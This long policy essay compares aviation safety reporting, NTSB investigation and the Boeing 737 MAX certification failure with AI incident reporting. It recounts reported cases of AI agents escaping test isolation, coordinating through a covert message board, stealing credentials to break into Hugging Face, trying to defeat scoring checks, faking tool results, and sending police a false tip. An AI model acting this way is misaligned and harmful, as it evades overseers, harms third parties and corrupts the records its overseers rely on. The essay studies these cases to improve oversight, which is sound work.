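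The visa forms did no harm, and a busy engineer could easily have dismissed them as a glitch. They look more serious next to the other cases. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic wrote that in most of the cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic looked at several events that had hurt nobody, noticed what they had in common and removed a hazard, which is how near-miss reporting should work. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines often failed to do this.

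Anthropic was slow to notice one of them, though. In July a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay. Even if California's law had covered the tip, a report in early October would probably have met the 15-day deadline, which starts when a developer discovers the incident. A developer that rarely checks its logs can therefore leave an incident unreported for months without breaking the law. The FAA's ten-day deadline starts when the pilot became aware of the violation or should have become aware of it. Similar wording in an AI law would give developers a reason to check their logs.

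Other companies disclosed less willingly. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Pilots are also tempted to wait until they know the whole story. A short deadline for an incomplete report can help counter that temptation.

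### Washington defines a near miss

Within days of Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, told developers to report incidents with their models immediately and to repair any damage promptly. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. But no federal statute clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

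A day later, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. Their definition of an incident is far broader than California's. By Hoefer's account, a control incident happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines the rules or safeguards that limit its task or keep it under human oversight. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, such as a prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material that the agent reads. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

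The visa applications look like a control incident under these terms. If a filter had blocked the model at the State Department's website, the attempt might have been a control near miss, which the agencies also offer channels for sharing. Under the guidance, a company should also analyze the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the system.

GovAI wants the mandatory rules to follow. Its brief recommends that they cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that developers draw up plans to fix failures, with someone checking that they do. A mandatory rule for near misses needs a limit. A large developer may run thousands of agents at once, and if every blocked action counted, the office receiving the reports would get more than it could handle. One possible model is Regulation 376/2014, which requires reports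 of significant events and leaves the rest to voluntary channels.

### Who would file the reports?

Aviation's system relies on reports from individuals, whereas the AI laws require companies to report. A company's report goes through managers and lawyers first, and they may not know about the near miss or may prefer not to know.

AI companies need individuals to report problems even though their computers log what agents do. An engineer can use logs to reconstruct an agent's actions far more exactly than a pilot can remember an approach, but somebody has to realise that there is something to look for. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

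The FAA can suspend pilots' licences, so it can encourage pilots to report near misses to NASA by promising not to. AI engineers have no such licence, and a regulator is unlikely to fine them for a badly designed test. They have more to fear from their employers, so the government would instead have to protect them from dismissal through employment law.

AI reports would also be harder to keep anonymous. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, so a report without a name or date could have come from any of thousands of crews. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI laboratories. Anyone in the industry who read about a model filing visa applications could probably guess the company, and inside it perhaps a dozen people would know which team ran the test. An AI version of the ASRS might have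 to publish less detail than NASA does, or wait until several companies have reported the same problem. Either would make its alerts less useful.

Finally, engineers need to trust whoever receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. NIST is the most like NASA of the agencies now involved in Washington, because it has technical staff and does not punish anyone. A channel designed by a defence official may suit urgent security breaches, but an engineer seems less likely to use it to admit that she misconfigured a test.

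### The case for a safe harbour, and against it

A candid report can also hurt the company that files it. Hoefer notes that it may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. Companies therefore have good reason to write as little as possible. A safe harbour is meant to remove that reason by legally promising that a report made in good faith will not be used to penalise whoever files it.

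GovAI recommends pilot schemes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already suggested provisions to protect companies from liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also proposed that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. This rewards reporting without changing anyone's right to sue, though the deposit would have to be very large to influence the richest developers.

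The main objection is that a careless company could skip precautions, promptly report the incidents that result and then claim protection under a safe harbour. In its review of a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the rest of the framework.

Supporters can reply that the ASRS protects individuals who made honest mistakes, and stops protecting them if there was an accident. This is a good defence of the ASRS, but it does not justify a safe harbour for companies, which most of the AI proposals contain.

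Aviation has a closer precedent in an FAA programme that, since 1990, has let airlines disclose violations they find in their own audits in exchange for reduced enforcement (IBM Center for The Business of Government). The airline and the FAA then work out a solution together. Russell Mills, who studied the programme, warns in Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA* that it cannot replace inspections, and that airlines would have no incentive to disclose anything without the threat of a fine. In one failure, Southwest Airlines kept flying aircraft after telling the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections of them for cracks. *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* (Mills and Reiss, 2017) uses the case to show how trust can lead regulators to ignore warning signs. In 2014 the Transportation Department's inspector general was still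 calling for better FAA oversight of the programme.

AI developers face no comparable threat of federal inspection or fines, so a federal safe harbour would protect them mainly from private lawsuits and state prosecutors. Those are among the few outside pressures on developers, so Congress would be giving up a lot, and might get only the reports that companies were willing to publish anyway.

Aviation's conditions would also need to change. The FAA asks whether a pilot broke a rule inadvertently, which separates honest mistakes from deliberate violations fairly well. But when a model does something nobody told it to do, the company can nearly always say this was unintended. A better test would be whether the company had ignored earlier warnings or skipped precautions it knew it needed. The requirement of five years without a violation would also be hard to carry over, because a developer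 running thousands of agents might lose its eligibility within weeks.

A narrower safe harbour would avoid most of this trouble. Congress could bar courts and regulators from using a near-miss report as evidence, while leaving the logs, emails and test results behind it available to anyone with a legal right to demand them. The protection would end once somebody was harmed. A company that had ignored its engineers' warnings would gain little by filing a report, because the emails containing those warnings could still be used in court.

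## Who should investigate when an AI system causes an incident?

Once an incident has been reported, someone still has to find out why it happened. The NTSB investigates airliner accidents in the United States, and neither the airline nor the manufacturer can choose what it examines. When an AI system causes an incident, the company that ran the model usually investigates itself and decides who else can take part.

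### How the NTSB works

The board's investigators take control of the wreckage and send the flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder to the board's own laboratory. They then divide the work among groups for subjects such as engines, weather and air traffic control.

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it lets the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and others join an investigation as "parties" if they can supply technical knowledge it needs. Their engineers help collect the facts under an NTSB investigator's direction. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, publish findings without permission or take part in the board's analysis, but they can submit proposed conclusions.

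A manufacturer has an obvious interest in blaming the pilots and the pilots' union has the opposite interest, but both see the same evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board can also remove a party from an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system because Tesla had released information without approval.

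At the end of a major investigation, the board's members vote on the findings, the recommendations and the "probable cause", their judgement of what caused the accident. The probable cause often includes failures by organisations as well as by the crew.

The NTSB is separate from the regulator. It also doesn't fine anyone, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet. Federal law keeps the board's report out of damages suits. If the report could decide a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the parties would fight over its wording and volunteer less information. Victims can still sue. Their lawyers can use the facts investigators gathered and hire experts to interpret them, but they cannot tell a jury what the board concluded.

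### The limits of a good investigation

The NTSB spent a year investigating the January 2025 collision between an airliner and a helicopter near Washington. It published more than 19,000 pages of evidence and issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). It also simulated the flight with ADS-B In, a traffic display that the airliner lacked. The airliner's crew would have heard a first warning when the helicopter was three miles ahead and a second 24 seconds later, 35 seconds before the collision.

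The board put much of the blame on the FAA. According to Shepardson, it found that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners, and had failed to review data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters. The FAA already had records of thousands of times helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport, the kind of near misses a reporting system is supposed to collect, but it did not act on them.

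The board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, a label it uses when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem or takes too long. The FAA had done some of what the board wanted. It had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and ordered that helicopters and aeroplanes be kept apart. Its administrator said the agency could act on ADS-B In without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. One bill on the subject had already failed in the House by a single vote.

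Even an investigator with full access can find the cause of a disaster and then wait years for it to be fixed. An AI investigator would have a harder time getting its recommendations adopted, because no federal agency is required by statute to respond to them.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents with these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

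They found they could leave each other messages in a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. From 8 July they also used flaws in that service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, found login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and broke into parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the break-in to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model. It reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, using AI for most of the reading. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. An official investigator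 would need to arrange access to unrestricted models before an incident to avoid the same delay.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company knew little at that point. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led its staff to suspicious activity by agents inside OpenAI's systems. On 20 July they found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had lost, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

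The company had received several earlier warnings:

- On about 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the software service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, closed that route and let testing resume on 7 July.

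OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had noticed it a week earlier. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The FAA failed in a similar way before the Washington collision. In both cases, people had the relevant information, but it either did not reach anyone who could have prevented the harm or did not prompt them to act.

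### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then invited in outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits between 29 July and 16 August, totalling six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They read messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

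About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, which OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and wrongly believed that a second check, based on their transcripts, would disqualify cheats. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not installed.

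Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, which recorded the attack but not the reasons for it. The finding is also useful to other developers because it suggests that impossible test questions can lead agents to behave dangerously.

METR and Redwood had agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement left out the following subjects:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
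- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure;
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

According to OpenAI's report, the research model behind most of the attack was trained during the weeks when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. It may have learned the behaviour during that training. An outside investigator would want to test that and ask why the on-call staff let the June run continue, but the public has only OpenAI's answers to both questions.

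The team could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said its own researchers could not use it either. It is reasonable to lock away a model that has just attacked another company, but OpenAI could presumably have let the team run it on an isolated computer, just as the NTSB would keep wreckage somewhere safe and examine it there.

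OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report had used more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions during drafting and editing. The NTSB does not have this worry because it can investigate a crash without an invitation from Boeing.

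OpenAI was willing to cooperate, and extended a visit planned for two days when the team pointed out gaps. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit the team received nearly 1,200, chosen by a broader search, and substantially revised its report. The revision shows how misleading an investigation can be if it relies on the evidence a company selects first. With the power to demand records, the team could have started with the fuller set.

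OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, and the outside investigators' report, published the same day, is 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version on the forum LessWrong, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and asked for "NTSB-level access". This criticism is fair about the terms of the investigation but too harsh on its findings, several of which embarrassed OpenAI. One of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed says he was the company's technical contact for the investigation (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026).

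### A government body investigates itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical report quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

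Cyber Daily reports that the institute opened an investigation within an hour of the discovery. It published its findings a week later, on 4 August. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the institute's own decisions. The institute had switched off some safeguards and given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they were forbidden to do there.

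Like OpenAI, the institute was investigating itself, and its case was far smaller, which made a quick report easier. But it detected the activity within about three days of it starting, before any victim had traced it, and had less reason to protect a product. It was less able than OpenAI to explain why the models behaved as they did, because other companies had trained them. A public investigator would have the same problem unless it could compel developers to hand over training records.

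### What an AI flight recorder would have to hold

The company under investigation often owns the evidence about an AI incident, and some of that evidence is routinely deleted. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Under those laws, a developer could report an incident on time and then delete the logs in a routine clean-up, unless a lawsuit or subpoena required it to keep them. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but if the audit takes place ten months after an incident, there may be little evidence left to examine.

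In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. They divide the causes of incidents into three kinds: those in the system, such as its training; those in the situation, such as an ambiguous task; and errors in the agent's understanding or decisions. An investigator needs different records to test for each kind of cause. The Hugging Face case shows what can go wrong with several of these records.

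| Record | What investigators would use it for | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | Identifying the model and running it again | Hugging Face could not identify the model, and METR could not run the main one |
| Prompts, including other agents' messages | Separating what people asked for from what the agent decided to do | Agents took assignments from each other |
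| Reasoning text | Working out the agent's aims | This revealed the agents' interest in how the test was scored |
| Tool calls and their results, with times | Putting events in order | The transcripts gave no times for individual actions |
| Permissions and credentials | Finding out what the agent could reach, and who allowed it | Many agents shared one credential |
| System and network logs | Checking the agent's record against an independent one | Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs |

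A model's reasoning text has no equivalent in a crash investigation, except perhaps the cockpit voice recording. Investigators should treat this text with some caution, because Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide the intention. A developer that trains its models this way could destroy evidence before an incident happens.

An airliner's crew cannot rewrite its flight data recorder, but OpenAI's agents tried hard to alter their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained faked tool results, all small and easy to spot. They found no case of an agent editing the underlying log afterwards, but could not rule it out. By 19 July agents had administrator control of the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents the next day. Developers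 would need to send logs to separate storage that the agents cannot reach or change.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the records. A flight data recorder keeps roughly the last 25 hours of operation, overwriting the oldest data as it goes. That is enough because people notice a crash at once, but they can take weeks to notice that an agent has misbehaved. When OpenAI replaced the compromised software service on 6 July, the new one started with an empty message board. The company says it preserved the old storage, but the outside team saw no board messages from before the change.

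A rule requiring several months of logs to be kept would cover most of the cases described so far, but for products with hundreds of millions of users it would mean storing a huge number of private conversations. Legislators could start by applying it to internal tests and to agents with access to sensitive systems, where most of the 2026 incidents began. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. It also recommends that the law require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it, which would have helped Hugging Face on 13 July.

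### Running the incident again

The NTSB had to simulate the Washington collision to find out what a traffic display would have changed, because it could not repeat the collision itself. An investigator of an AI incident who has the model's weights, the prompt and a copy of the tools can run the actual model again, change one detail and compare the results.

In the UK incident, the institute had not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do online, which might explain why they attacked outside targets. An investigator could test this explanation more directly than most crash investigators can test theirs, by adding such an instruction and running the challenge again in a sealed copy of the environment. If the agents still attacked outside targets as often, the missing instruction would be a poor explanation.

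However, a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the institute's original runs. If every run had the same chance of going wrong, an investigator who repeated the test 20 times would still have nearly one chance in five of seeing nothing unusual, though the real odds would differ between models. A developer could honestly report that it had failed to reproduce an incident because it had not run the test enough times.

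The conditions of an incident are also difficult to recreate. Websites change, and the Hugging Face attack arose from exchanges among hundreds of agents, so an investigator who ran one of them alone would probably learn little. Models may also detect the replay and behave better, so good behavior in a replay would not prove that a developer had fixed the problem.

An AI incident can leave more evidence than people can read. Many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments) each, and the outside team used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI to analyse them. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent had acted maliciously. The team found no sign that it had lied, but doubted they would have noticed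 if it had. Investigators could reduce this risk by having models from several developers read the same transcripts and checking by hand where they disagree.

### Who should do it?

METR wants companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It would like independent researchers to lead or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies could start immediately, but they would still choose the researchers and could refuse them access.

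Two bills would create a public investigator instead. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

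The US tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021. Its members came from government agencies and technology companies. In 2024 the board published a report that sharply criticized Microsoft for security failures that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. But the board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and some members worked for competitors of companies it might investigate. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

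A new board should therefore be established by statute and have full-time members with fixed terms, as the NTSB does. That offers only partial protection, since President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025, before the vice-chair's term ended. The board would also need the power to demand logs, question staff and have a model run under its supervision. Without that power, it would depend on the company's goodwill, as METR and Redwood did.

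Choosing board members is harder than in aviation, because a large share of the people who understand frontier models work for a few developers or own shares in them. The NTSB's party system would help, because it would let OpenAI's engineers explain their systems to the board without voting on its conclusions. Under that system, parties with opposing interests also watch each other. This is harder to copy, since OpenAI would not want Anthropic's engineers reading about its unreleased models. Independent evaluators and the victim's engineers could watch the developer instead of its rivals.

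If the board could examine only cyberattacks, it would have no role when a model files false visa applications or sends the police a false tip. But it could not investigate everything. Nolan reports that OpenAI alone had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents by early October. GovAI would require independent investigations only of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. That seems right, provided the board, not the developer, decides what is serious.

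Congress would also have to decide how courts may use the board's findings. Fear of lawsuits discourages both candid reports and thorough analysis of causes, according to a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). If Congress copied the NTSB's rule, a public board would write the analysis and courts would not admit its conclusions, but plaintiffs could still get the logs. This would solve only part of the problem, because the rule would not protect a company's own internal analysis. Companies would therefore remain cautious about analysing incidents too small for the board to take up.

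Setting up such a board would probably take years. A duty to preserve evidence could take effect much sooner because it needs no new agency. A board that opened in 2028 could then investigate incidents from 2027.

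## What went wrong when Boeing staff certified aircraft for the regulator?

Certification is meant to prevent crashes by keeping dangerous designs out of service, but it failed to do so with Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two years later, two of them had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's own employees had done most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

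### How company engineers come to work for the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to check every system on every new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design better. It has therefore delegated some of this checking to them for more than 50 years, as regulators in other countries do. The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

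Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a company instead of a person. The company sets up a unit, chooses its members and manages them. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, called authorised representatives.

Suppose Boeing designs a new hydraulic pump. Its engineers test the pump and write up the evidence that it meets the FAA's requirements. An authorised representative, who also works for Boeing, decides from this evidence, on the FAA's behalf, whether the pump complies. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the largest risks, before it issues a certificate. It should delegate approval only for well-understood or low-risk designs and leave new and safety-critical ones to its own engineers.

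Boeing paid and supervised the representatives. Its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA, an arrangement the FAA wanted partly to reduce the number of queries its experts had to answer. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel commissioned by the FAA, found that these layers kept representatives from raising concerns freely. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, which left one engineer for roughly every 60 representatives.

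In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. A high share was normal, since in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The choice of tasks matters more than the number. According to the panel, the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, and later delegated it to Boeing.

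### Why the MAX needed MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design that sits very close to the ground. The new engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could now push it higher still and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilot's control column also slackened during a test manoeuvre in which the FAA requires a smooth feel.

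Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

Each MAX had two sensors to measure this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. It could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

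Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the FAA's decision could cost Boeing almost $400 million. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make MCAS look minor.

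On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening, and the crew used the cut-off switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely in Jakarta. After this near miss, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, which the next crew most needed to know about. The following day MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

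On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 on board.

An airliner should survive the failure of one sensor, because sensors fail even at well-run airlines. Some commentators instead blamed the airlines' maintenance or their pilots. There were real faults at Lion Air, where a mechanic supplied photographs of the sensor repair that turned out to show a different aircraft.

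### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

The House committee obtained internal emails and test records showing how early people at Boeing had noticed the dangers. The FAA could have stepped in at each of the following points if it had known what Boeing knew.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What a fully informed FAA could have done |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Rejected Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react |
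| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim | Treated MCAS as new and kept its review in-house |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS | Required MCAS to compare both sensors |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a version of MCAS with more power to move the stabiliser at low speed | Demanded a new safety analysis, and kept MCAS in the pilots' manual |
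| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | Ordered tests with a faulty sensor |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAXs | Ordered an immediate repair |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

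The best chance to prevent the crashes probably came in March 2016, when Boeing approved a more powerful version of MCAS and, within hours, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing did not repeat its safety evaluation after the redesign or analyse what would happen if parts of the system failed.

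Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, and had called it "new". The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings contained limited information and presented MCAS as a change to speed trim that would activate only in certain conditions. Both accounts can be true, because the FAA could know that MCAS existed without knowing how much it could do. The international panel found that the details had reached separate groups at the agency in fragments. It believed that FAA engineers who had all the details would probably have opened a formal review, which would have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

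Senior people at Boeing also lacked important information about MCAS. The MAX's chief project engineer, who approved the more powerful version of MCAS, told the committee he had not known that the system relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond.

Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to repair the sensor alert, when it would launch a larger model, the 737-10. An authorised representative agreed to the delay. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the broken alert and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

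After that crash, the FAA had one more chance to act. Boeing and the FAA both warned airlines in the first week or so, but neither warning mentioned MCAS, and the FAA had removed a reference to it from its draft. Boeing told airlines about MCAS on 10 November, and the MAX kept flying for another four months.

### The 2016 survey of Boeing's representatives

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of the more than 520 who answered, 39% had perceived "undue pressure", most of them more than once, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower, not Boeing, gave the results to Congress.

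If Boeing invited all of its roughly 1,500 representatives, only about a third answered, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The share of all representatives who felt pressure could therefore be well below 39%. But even if none of those who didn't answer felt pressure, the roughly 200 people who did would be nearly one in seven of the unit, which is a lot for a group whose job is to be independent of their managers.

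Bloomberg reported that the survey covered employees working on a range of airliners, so it cannot show how common pressure was on the MAX. It also does not show that anyone approved an unsafe design because of pressure. Respondents blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role. According to The Wall Street Journal, the presentation of the results included a warning about conflict when employees have to develop a technical proposal and then approve it.

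Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, cited a different figure to Congress, saying that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But employees who know the procedure may still be afraid to use it.

Later surveys suggest that the problem outlasted the crashes. In a 2019 survey, 44% of respondents reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review. In 2021 the FAA told Boeing that the company's culture appeared to make it hard for representatives to communicate openly with the agency, although HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* notes that it was unclear how many people the FAA had interviewed. In a 2022 survey by an outside firm for Boeing, 24.1% of respondents had some concern about retaliation (Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated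 Workforce*). Nearly half of the engineers thought interference by managers had eased, but almost as many saw no change. The fall from 37% to 24.1% is encouraging, but different organisations ran the two surveys and may have worded the questions differently.

### Which explanation fits best?

Delegation alone explains little of what went wrong. US airlines had a single passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers were already doing much of their own certification. On the MAX, company engineers with delegated authority noticed the danger. They asked about the single sensor and about repeated activation, which an FAA engineer who knew the software less well might have missed. Their colleagues explained the concerns away, and nobody passed them on. The form that delegation took under ODA is easier to blame. An engineer who had worked under both ODA and the earlier system told *The Seattle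 Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

The plan to play down MCAS is strong evidence of concealment. The minutes of the 2013 meeting record a warning of "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. In a 2021 criminal settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. But much of Boeing's silence was legal. It had no duty to share the ten-second test result, and the committee concedes that some of the representatives' failures to inform the FAA broke no rule.

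The international panel doubted that the FAA had enough experienced engineers to review all of Boeing's programmes. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, one employee likened dealing with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of staff responded, but 56% of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Hiring more engineers would not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the ones they had. They sided with Boeing against their own specialists over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The committee called this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it oversaw.

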